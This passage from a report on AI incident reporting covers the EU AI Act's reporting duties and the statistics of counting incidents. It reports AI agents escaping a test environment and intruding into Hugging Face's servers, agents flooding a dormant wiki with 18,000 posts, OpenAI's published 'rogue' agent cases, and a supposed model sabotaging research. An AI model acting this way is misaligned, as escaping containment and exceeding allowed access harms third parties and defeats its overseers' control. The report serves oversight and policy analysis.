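Other parts of the law support him. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On a strict reading, an unreleased model therefore can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so Article 55 doesn't apply to it. In its summary of the Act, the European Commission also places research and development before market release outside the Act's scope.

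An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews the opposing view. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

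The comparison explains why a regulator would want this power, but the exclusion depends on whether the model has been released, not on where its effects occur. The exception for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial to gather data on a system used for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend to run a trial on Hugging Face.

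The Commission has better arguments. The exclusion covers testing as an activity, and an agent breaking into another company's servers has arguably stopped taking part in a test. Recital 115 of the Act also describes the reporting duty as arising when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. If the duty could never arise before release, the word "development" would add little. The Code also commits its signatories to report serious incidents over the model's whole lifecycle, which, under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, starts with the main training run.

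A recital can guide the reading of an article but can't override it, so Scannell's reading seems stronger for a model that has only been in testing, though less clearly than he suggests. The exclusion covers only testing before release, so it doesn't apply when a company tests a model that is already on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by July, OpenAI could not have relied on the exclusion for that model. But OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it never released.

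Companies also use unreleased models for their own work, such as writing code. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Recital 97 supports this, as it exempts a company's internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential for providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. Using a model to write most of the code for a commercial chatbot might well fail the first condition. OpenAI and the Commission have not said publicly whether the agents on the wiki ran on a released model, an internal one or one in testing.

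Even if the Act applies, only serious incidents have to be reported. At Hugging Face nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed irreversibly, and the damage to property appears to have been small. The most plausible category is a breach of fundamental-rights law, because the EU's Charter protects personal data. When it announced the intrusion, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the agents had reached partners' or customers' data. Classification is simpler under the Code, because an intrusion of this kind is a cyberattack and the main question is whether it was serious.

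The wiki incident is harder to classify. If the Commission's draft test for property applied, someone could argue that 18,000 unwanted posts had made the site unfit for its intended use. But the site was dormant, and it's unclear whether a website counts as property. The Next Web concluded that there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behaviour that has no concrete consequences. The same gap exists for near misses with high-risk systems.

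Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It fell within the duty partly because the victim had European customers, the intrusion was a recognisable cyberattack, and the provider had signed the Code. These features could easily be absent next time. If an unreleased model sabotaged a research project inside its own company, there would be no victim with European customers and no recognisable cyberattack, even if the incident revealed a lot about the model.

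MLex (2026) reported that some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should amend the Act to cover models in testing. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, which EU law doesn't currently require. Arnold and Llerena make a similar case about the American state laws, arguing that the duty to report should depend on how much an event would teach the government about risk. They reason that regulators often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or whether its developer lost control of it, until they have the information a report would contain.

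Wider reporting would cost companies more, and writing reports during an emergency could distract staff from fixing it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first, a fuller report once the incident is over, and periodic reports for events that don't need a quick response. The Code already has staged reports, so in the EU the extra burden would come mainly from covering more events.

### The AI Office asks its own questions

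The AI Office can seek information without waiting for incident reports. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies in the EU. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models, which could bring in incidents that a provider has missed or withheld.

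The Commission's tone hardened in September, when Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems, according to the German news agency dpa-AFX (2026, *KI-Angriffe*).

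Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Independent experts who advise the Office told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may be going unreported.

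In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there have been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor.

The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law, and these events don't show that one did. But a formal request has more force than asking for voluntary disclosure, because the Commission can fine a provider that supplies incomplete information. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The groups also want the EU to be able to check what companies tell it, since the most demanding duties depend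 on the companies' own declarations.

### What could a statistician learn from these reports?

Outsiders can identify one formal report for 2026, or two if The Next Web is right about the wiki. That is too few to calculate an incident rate, and the AI Office may have received other reports that nobody has mentioned in public.

OpenAI itself has published many more cases. In mid-September it announced a new internal framework for disclosing misalignment faster and published further examples. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

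Dividing the one or two formal reports by the 19 published cases (5% or 11%) doesn't give the reporting fraction, the share of incidents that a company detected and reported. The 19 are cases of misalignment, and many may have caused none of the harms that trigger the legal duty. They also include only cases that OpenAI or someone else had found by October and that OpenAI chose to publish. Outsiders were the first to disclose both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents, so there may well be others that nobody has noticed.

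The concentration in May and June is similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI's agents may have misbehaved more often in those months, perhaps because of a particular model or experiment. But the wiki and RubyGems incidents also date from the spring, so OpenAI may have searched that period more thoroughly after the researchers' disclosures. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need to know which logs OpenAI searched and how many tasks its agents carried out each month.

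Comparing companies would be even riskier. A firm that searches its logs and publishes 19 cases looks worse than a competitor that doesn't search and publishes none, so customers or regulators who ranked them by number of cases would reward the firm that knew less about its models. This should be less of a problem with mandatory reports, because every provider of a systemic-risk model has the same duty, but only if companies interpret that duty in roughly the same way, and the dispute over testing shows that they might not.

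The formal reports have some advantages over voluntary ones. They should follow a common template, include a root-cause analysis and continue until the incident is resolved, and the company can't choose to leave out required details. Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders couldn't answer about the Hugging Face incident in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Engineers at other companies could learn a lot about what to fix from a report that answered these questions well, even though it would cover only one incident. However, GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require developers to routinely share such lessons with the rest of the industry.

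The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one incident. The events described above amount to five incidents if Anthropic's access to three organisations counts as one and its visa applications as another. Counting by affected organisation gives seven. Counting each unwanted post or application separately gives more than 18,000, nearly all from one dormant wiki. The Code also lets a provider combine several similar incidents in a single report. OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the Commission's question about how many incidents they have had will be comparable only if the AI Office has told them what to count as one incident.

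## What does it take to turn incident reports into a measure of reliability?

A count of incident reports measures reliability or harm only after someone has divided it by the amount of use and corrected it for the incidents that nobody reported. On average, the number of reports an authority receives is the product of three quantities:

expected reports = incident rate × exposure × reporting fraction

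Exposure is the amount of use during which incidents could have occurred, such as the number of decisions a system made. The reporting fraction is the share of incidents that someone detected and reported. Twelve reports could come from a tool that had 12 incidents in a million decisions, all of which reached the authority, or from one that had 120 incidents in a million decisions, of which 10% did. To estimate the incident rate, the exposure or the reporting fraction from the count, an analyst needs to know the other two.

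Suppose two hiring tools, A and B, each make one million decisions in a year. A's vendor and customers report 80% of incidents to the authorities, while B's report 10%. If the authorities receive 12 reports about A and 4 about B, dividing each count by its reporting fraction gives 15 incidents per million decisions for A and 40 for B. Ranking the tools by report counts would make B look three times as safe as A, although it had more incidents.

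The reporting fraction can be low even if nobody hides anything. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a public incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the database has to pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. If each filter lost a fifth of the incidents that reached it, about a quarter of all incidents would end up in the database. Reports to an authority pass through similar steps.

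Incident report counts can be a poor measure of safety, as English hospitals show. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed 5.9 million reports from a decade of a national scheme. Acute hospitals filed about 67,000 reports between 2003 and 2005 and more than a million in a single year by 2013, but they had surely not become that much more dangerous. Hospitals' reporting rates had no significant association with mortality or patient satisfaction. Rates were somewhat higher where surveyed staff felt encouraged to report (correlation 0.26) and lower where they expected punishment (−0.18). These correlations are weak, so reporting culture, as the survey measured it, explains only a little of the variation. Howell and colleagues concluded that reporting rates should not be used to assess a hospital's safety.

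Comparing one system with itself over time is easier, because a constant reporting fraction cancels out. If a vendor always reports 30% of incidents, a doubling of its reports indicates a doubling of incidents, given equal use. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they classify trends instead of estimating absolute rates. The method works badly for a new reporting scheme, in which companies are still learning what to report. If the reporting fraction rises from 40% to 80%, the data look the same as if the incident rate had doubled.

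### How much of a difference could be chance?

A tool with a constant incident rate will still have more incidents in some years than in others. If incidents occur independently and at a constant average rate, their number in a given period follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. An analyst can use this distribution to work out which average rates are compatible with an observed count.

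For 12 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the average number is about 6.2 to 21.0. If the average were 6.2, 12 or more reports would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 21.0, 12 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* describes this method for relapses in neurological disease. For the hiring tools, the analyst also has to divide by the reporting fraction.

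| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in one million decisions | 12 | 4 |
| 95% interval for the expected number of reports | 6.2 to 21.0 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| Reporting fraction | 80% | 10% |
| Estimated incidents per million decisions | 15 | 40 |
| 95% interval for incidents per million decisions | 7.8 to 26 | 11 to 102 |

B is probably worse than A, but the corrected intervals overlap, so the evidence is weak. If the two tools had the same true rate, B would still get 4 or more of the 16 reports about 9% of the time.

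The precision of the rate depends on the number of reports, not the number of decisions. For 30 reports, a table from McGill University gives a 95% interval of 20.2 to 42.8, so the upper limit is about twice the lower one. Narrowing the interval to within 10% of the estimate on either side takes nearly 400 reports.

If B's reporting fraction could be anything from 5% to 20%, its estimated rate could be anything from 20 to 80 per million, before accounting for chance. Even ten years of data would not narrow that range, because more reports do not reduce the uncertainty about the reporting fraction.

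Many systems will have no reports in a given year. For these, statisticians use the rule of three. If no event occurs in *n* uses, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a system with a rate of 3/*n* would get through *n* uses without an event only about 5% of the time. A European Commission guideline on medicines applies the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials. If none of 3,600 patients had the reaction, the true frequency could still be as high as 1 in 1,200. Under the same guideline, companies should not base a side effect's stated frequency on rates of spontaneous reports from doctors and patients.

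A new hiring tool with no incidents in 100,000 decisions could therefore have a true rate of up to 30 per million, twice the estimate for tool A. This assumes that every incident would have been reported. If only 10% are reported, the limit rises to 300 per million. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about burglary. A city where 99% of people say they had no burglaries gives much better evidence that burglary is rare than one where 10% say so and the rest don't respond. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long.

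Regulators may care most about whether a system is getting worse. Suppose an authority compares two periods with equal use and equally complete reporting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the incident rate at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly 70 reports in all, about 23 from the first period and 47 from the second. Detecting a 50% increase takes nearly 200 reports, and a 20% increase takes more than 900.

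Tool A, with 12 reports a year, is far short of this. If its incident rate doubled, comparing one year with the next would miss the change about half the time. Collecting 70 reports would take nearly two years before the doubling and two years after it, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the software several times. Pooling reports from similar tools would be faster, but would only show whether the group as a whole had become worse.

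### Can two incomplete lists reveal what both missed?

The reporting fraction is the hardest of the three quantities to find, because nobody has a list of unreported incidents. One option is to check a random sample of decisions, which works well for common errors but badly for rare ones. At tool A's estimated rate, a check of 10,000 decisions would most likely find no incidents.

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents both lists missed. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing a first catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. If half the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

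Suppose providers report 60 incidents with hiring tools, and equality bodies independently learn of 40 from complaints. Twenty incidents are on both lists, so providers reported half of the incidents the equality bodies knew about. If the providers' reporting fraction is also 50% for incidents in general, the total is 120 (60 × 40 ÷ 20). The two lists together contain 80 different incidents, so about 40 are on neither.

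Researchers have used the method to correct disease rates. Among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War, recorded rates of the nerve disease ALS were 0.57 per 100,000 a year for those deployed to the Gulf and 0.38 for the rest. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) raised these to 0.76 and 0.44 after estimating the missing cases. This increased the ratio between the groups from 1.5 to 1.7, because a larger share of cases among deployed personnel had gone unrecorded. But the result depended on the statistical model. The preferred model estimated 53 cases among deployed personnel, while others estimated as few as 40.

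The simple formula assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This assumption often fails because some incidents are much easier to notice than others. Suppose the hiring tools caused 750 incidents. Thirty were conspicuous, and each list included 80% of them. The other 720 were subtle, and providers reported 5% of them while complaints revealed about 2%. On average, this produces the same three numbers: 60 provider reports, 40 complaints and an overlap of 20. The formula would again give 120, although the true total is more than six times that and the true reporting fraction is 8%.

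Under the EU rules, the lists can depend on each other in ways that make the estimated total too low or too high. Deployers must inform both the provider and the authority, so one discovery can put the same incident on two lists. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The limits on duplicate reporting send different harms to different authorities, so the lists hardly overlap and the estimate is far too high. The analyst also has to recognise the same incident on both lists, which is difficult without a common reference number.

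These failures can't be seen in the result. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied capture-recapture to incomplete logs of AI agents, where the true number of actions was known. The estimates worked under favourable conditions but went wrong, with no sign of it in the output, when the chance of losing a record depended on the type of action or when records were matched inexactly. A third list helps because the analyst can then model the dependence between pairs of lists, but this still requires an assumption about all three that the data can't test. Capture-recapture is therefore better at showing that many incidents are missing than at estimating the reporting fraction precisely enough to rank companies.

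### Which unit of use should the count be divided by?

Exposure is easier to measure than the reporting fraction because software can count its own uses, but it requires choosing a unit. The natural choices for AI are decisions, users, hours of operation and people affected, and the same system can look much more or less reliable depending on which is used.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in every 1,000 decisions. An employer might find that acceptable, but if many employers use the tool, a qualified person who applies for 50 jobs has about a 5% chance of being wrongly rejected at least once. An error rate per decision is therefore more useful to the vendor's engineers, while an equality body would be better served by a rate per person affected. For a machine that runs continuously, incidents can be counted per hour of operation, much as a car's can be counted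 per mile.

The choice of denominator can also change a ranking. Suppose two chatbots each have a million users and 10 incidents a year, but people hold 100 million conversations with the first and 10 million with the second. They have the same rate per user, but the first chatbot's rate per conversation is a tenth of the second's.

Mengesha and colleagues require analysts to state whom or what they are counting, what exposes that group to the risk, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Their main example covers conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a failure if the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimate 2.4 million failures in 4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 12 million in 2025. Failures rose by a factor of about 1.7, but the number of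 conversations tripled, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. Both trends matter, because more conversations went wrong even though the average conversation became safer.

This example shows why exposure matters, but it is weak evidence about chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of failures by multiplying the estimated number of conversations by a failure rate derived from OpenAI's published tests. The fall in the rate therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's tests and is assumed to apply to every other company's chatbot. The tests also used deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, but they gave this conclusion a 59% probability after roughly allowing for uncertainty.

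Very different uses of AI can't be measured in the same unit. A loan decision takes a second and may lead to someone losing their home, while an hour of robotic surgery involves thousands of small movements and a single patient. No number of loan decisions naturally equals an hour of surgery, so anyone who put both on one scale could make either look safer by changing the conversion. The same problem arises within a single general-purpose model. Dividing its incidents by its total number of messages would mix medical questions with requests to shorten an email, so a surge in email editing would make the model look safer even if its medical answers stayed the same.

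Even when two systems are measured in the same unit, a different mix of uses can reverse the comparison between them. Suppose two scan readers, C and D, each read 10 million scans.

| | C: scans | C: incidents | D: scans | D: incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 9 million | 90 | 1 million | 8 |
| Emergency scans | 1 million | 100 | 9 million | 720 |
| All scans | 10 million | 190 | 10 million | 728 |

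D's incident rate is 20% lower than C's for both routine and emergency scans. Yet its overall rate is almost four times as high, because hospitals use it mainly for the harder emergency scans. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that pooling drug trials carelessly can reverse an association in the same way. Comparing rates within each type of scan avoids the problem, but it divides the reports into smaller groups and widens every uncertainty interval.

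### Is a fault that harms a thousand people one incident?

The numerator needs a unit too. If a faulty update makes a hiring tool wrongly reject 1,000 applicants, an analyst could record one incident or a thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems, along with whether a recurring fault counts as a new incident each time.

Existing incident collections differ in what one record represents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives each event one record, however many victims it had, and warns against treating records as if they represented equal numbers of people. Mengesha and colleagues found that some entries in another database describe a single harm and others describe hundreds, so they estimated the number of harms in each entry.

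Counting faults suits engineers, who need to know how often they will have something to fix. But it is a misleading measure of harm, because a company with two faults that each hurt one person would look worse than a company with one fault that hurt a thousand. Counting people avoids this problem but can create false precision. If the tool made a million decisions and 1,000 were wrongful rejections, the Poisson formula gives an interval of 939 to 1,064 wrongful rejections per million decisions. But the formula assumes independent events, and these rejections all had the same cause. The next year might bring no faulty update, or one that wrongly rejects 20,000 people. Counted as one fault, the same evidence gives an interval of 0.03 to 5.6 faults per million decisions.

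A better solution is to record both the number of incidents and the number of victims. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) treats each incident at sea as one event with a number of deaths, and estimates total incidents and total deaths separately. The distinction also matters when correcting for missing reports. Large incidents are presumably easier to notice, so unreported ones will tend to be smaller. If half of all incidents go unreported, doubling the known number of victims would then overstate the total.

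### How should different harms be combined?

If a system causes several kinds of harm, combining them into a single metric requires a severity weight for each kind. The analyst multiplies the number of harms of each kind by its weight, adds the results and divides by exposure.

Combining different harms into one score requires a judgement about how much each should count. Suppose that, per million uses, one system causes 1 death and 20 minor injuries, and another causes no deaths and 200 minor injuries. If a death counts as much as 100 minor injuries, the first system scores 120 and the second 200, so the second is worse. If a death counts as much as 1,000, the first scores 1,020 and is worse. The ranking reverses at a weight of 180, and no data on either system can determine whether the right weight is above or below that. Weighing a death against a discriminatory refusal of a loan is even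 harder. A plain total also involves a judgement, because it counts a death and a minor injury equally.

Reporting frameworks also differ in what they include in severity. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase's proposal adds whether a harm can be put right, whether people had a choice about being exposed to it, and how often it occurs. A metric that multiplied the incident rate by a severity weight that includes frequency would count frequency twice.

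Heavy weights also make a score unstable. If each death has a weight of 1,000, nearly all of the first system's score comes from one death. One observed death is compatible with an average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 deaths, so the score could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 5,600. Publishing the rate of each kind of harm separately, alongside any weighted score, would let readers apply their own weights and see how few events the score depends on.

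Even a perfect harm metric would not measure reliability. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure leads to harm. Suppose one AI tool for reading scans makes 10,000 errors per million scans, and doctors catch all but 10 of them before anyone is hurt. Another makes only 20 errors per million, but half of them hurt a patient. Both cause 10 harms per million scans, although the first fails 500 times as often. If doctors stopped checking the results, the first tool could cause up to 10,000 harms per million scans and the second at most 20.

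The two tools would look equally reliable in serious-incident reports until the checks stopped. To tell them apart earlier, an analyst would need either tests with known error rates or records of failures that people caught in time. The English hospital scheme collects such records. Of its reports, 70% described incidents that did no harm, and fewer than 1% involved severe harm or death. For high-risk AI systems, such records would have to come from providers' monitoring data.

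## What happens when researchers count AI incidents today?

The EU's incident reports are confidential, so researchers who count AI incidents work mostly from news stories. They have thousands of records but very little data on how much people use the systems involved.

### Where the public collections get their cases

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. It covers real-world harms and near harms from AI systems. Anyone can submit a case, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database in spring 2026, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most contributors had come across an article and sent it in, so the database depends heavily on what a fairly small group of people happens to read.

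The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. They also classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles.

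The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers a very broad range of events. In November 2026, its hazards included a German official's forecast of 800,000 lost jobs over 15 years and Norway's limits on new data centres. Its incidents included an Australian airline's plan to cut 850 jobs.

The AIAAIC repository is an independent public-interest project that records incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires that the event "becomes public", so it excludes harms that nobody has publicised.

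The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the AIID's cases by cause, type of risk, severity and EU risk level, and adds no cases of its own. It covered 1,600 incidents at the time of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*.

The labels come from several taxonomies that classify different aspects of an incident. The MIT causal taxonomy covers who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it arose. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers the system's purpose, the technology it used and what went wrong technically, with each label marked as known or only potential. The harm framework from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible harms, such as injury, from intangible ones. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven areas of risk with 24 subdivisions. A wrongful arrest after a false face match could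 correctly be classified as a failure caused by biased training data in one taxonomy and as a human-rights violation in another.

Sidhu and colleagues found that the AIID hosts several taxonomies, none of which covers the whole database. The MIT tracker fills this gap with automated labels. They also point out that categories become outdated. A list of technologies written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other", but revising the list would break comparisons with earlier years.

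### Why the totals grow

AIID incident numbers had reached 1253 by the end of October 2025, according to Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*. By mid-November 2026 they had reached 1828, an increase of 46% in just over a year. The OECD's monitor grew from 14,530 incidents and hazards in spring 2026 to about 18,935 on 10 November. In the last eight weeks of that period it added about 23 a day. (The OECD's methodology page gives the daily average as both 10 and 30.)

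These numbers would grow even if AI became no more dangerous, because more people use it each year. Journalists may also report a larger share of incidents. The AIID's analysis of its early years found that coverage of robot incidents fell sharply after 2018, and attributed the drop to a shift in journalism.

Editors' choices also affect the counts. Of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026, at least 15 concerned manipulated media in Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that election coverage had prompted him to search local reporting and work backwards. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. The same batch includes events from as early as 2020, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the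 AIID keeps updating its figures for past years. Any comparison of last year with the year before therefore relies on two unfinished counts, and the more recent one is probably less complete.

The OECD's automated monitor can count the same event more than once. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. A death that leads to a lawsuit and then a trial could become three incidents. The OECD also switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024 and is still reprocessing its earlier records, so part of any change in incident counts across that date may come from the change in method.

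Mengesha and colleagues show how large these effects can be. They searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using this share partly corrects for growing media interest in AI, but it doesn't measure safety. If newspapers published twice as many stories about AI companies' stock prices, the share would fall even if no system became safer.

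Collections of press reports also distort the picture of which harms occur. Mengesha and colleagues judge that an incident is most likely to enter a database if it is sudden, dramatic, clearly due to AI and covered in English. They say a database would be likely to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where people don't speak English. The EU's high-risk rules address this kind of harm. In the AIID's May–July batch, 27 entries concerned scams, 25 concerned political influence, and a total of 5 concerned jobs, pricing and profiling.

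### Can analysts correct the counts?

Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw incident counts. Analysts count things that are defined differently, can't distinguish a more dangerous system from a more widely used one, treat missing data as an absence of harm, and rely on totals that are sensitive to reporting bias.

Under this method, an analyst defines what to count, then estimates harm and exposure for two periods. The analyst prefers an authoritative source, then a combination of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the plausible range still covers more than a factor of 100, the analyst declines to answer.

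The two trends together give one of four results. A risk is "escalating" if use and harm per use are both rising, and "mitigating" if use is rising but harm per use is falling. If use is falling, the risk is "concentrating" when harm per use is rising and "receding" when harm per use is falling too. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value very probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many random values within these ranges and reports how often each result occurs.

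Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on five questions, two of which produced an answer.

| Question | Harm | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' failures in US conversations about suicide or self-harm | Up by a factor of 1.7 | Up by a factor of 3 | Mitigating (59%) |
| US autonomous-vehicle incidents with injury or property damage | 537 in 2024, 1,021 in 2025 | 57 million miles, then 187 million | Mitigating (91%) |
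| AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms | Sources conflict | Unknown | Unclassifiable |
| US wrongful arrests after false face matches | A few known cases a year | Rising, by an uncertain amount | Unclassifiable |
| US losses to deepfake investment scams | Fraud complaints up by a factor of 1.5 | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

For autonomous vehicles, the incident rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The harm figures are good because American law requires companies to report such crashes, but the mileage is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the industry's 2025 mileage by scaling up that of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only the lower estimate, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4, and using only the higher, about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the fall seems fairly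 solid.

The other three questions can't be answered, for different reasons. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. That fall may only reflect a change in which organisations contributed data. Nobody knows how many attacks fail, because attackers don't report them. For face recognition, there are records of about 60,000 searches by seven US federal agencies over several years, but no inventory of searches by state and local police, who do most of them. Survey research suggests that under 5% of fraud victims complain to a consumer or government body.

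The percentages in the table are less exact than they look, because they depend on uncertainty factors that the analysts estimated roughly, without a formal model of error. The method also gives only the direction of a trend between two periods, so it would miss a spike that had subsided by the end of the second. It may be most useful for showing which missing figures prevent an answer. For all three questions it could not answer, these include a usable measure of exposure.

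### What the record shows about monitoring

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AIID to ask whether companies had done the monitoring and reporting called for in the EU AI Act, the GDPR, and a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency.

The researchers started with 1,365 incidents and used keyword searches and manual review to select 1,123 relevant to governance after release. Excluding deliberate misuse and pure misinformation left 568. Two more rounds of review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases, leaving 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. An automated analysis then searched the reports and database fields for signs that companies had followed each rule. For example, it counted words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system.

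In 77.1% of the incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Of the incidents to which they thought Article 73 applied, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report. In 57.5% of cases, a company had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after outside pressure. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, and for 92.2% of these there was too little information on record to reach any verdict.

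Companies' own monitoring found only 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts found the rest. Of the 24 found internally, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with the AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring strongly indicates better compliance and plausibly contributes to it.

That comparison is nearly circular. Evidence of compliance with Article 72 included how the incident was detected, so an incident that a company found through its own monitoring was very likely to count as monitored. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether monitoring improves anything else a company does.

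The 77.1% figure doesn't measure lawbreaking either. The high-risk duties very likely won't apply before December 2027, and many of the incidents happened outside the EU or involved systems that aren't high-risk. News reports also rarely mention a company's monitoring plan, even if it has one. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documentation can reflect a reporting limitation, and that the AIID probably under-represents problems that companies found and fixed quietly. They leave it to future work to check their automated coding against experts' judgements.

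The study shows that outsiders can learn little about a company's safeguards from press coverage. A regulator who wanted to know whether companies monitor their systems would have to ask the companies.

### Would two people classify the same incident in the same way?

A count of serious incidents by cause is no more reliable than the labels it uses. Researchers test labels by having two people classify the same cases, and usually report the result as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two people each call 90% of incidents minor, they would agree on 82% of them by chance, so agreeing on 91% would give a kappa of only 0.5.

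The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified the same ten incidents. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit when ratings are close, was 0.56 for the system's risk level under the EU AI Act and 0.31 for the severity of harm. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the low score for severity suggests that counts of only serious incidents could be unreliable.

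The pilot also tested eight language models against the labels that the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. Several models matched the human level of agreement on severity, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk level. The team then used a model to study the errors and clarify the instructions, and the best model reached the human level on everything. However, the instructions were tuned on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for new ones. The team plans a larger test.

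Agreement on causes varies more:

- *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, had coders independently classify a sample of 150. They agreed acceptably on the type of harm but only moderately on how the system had failed.
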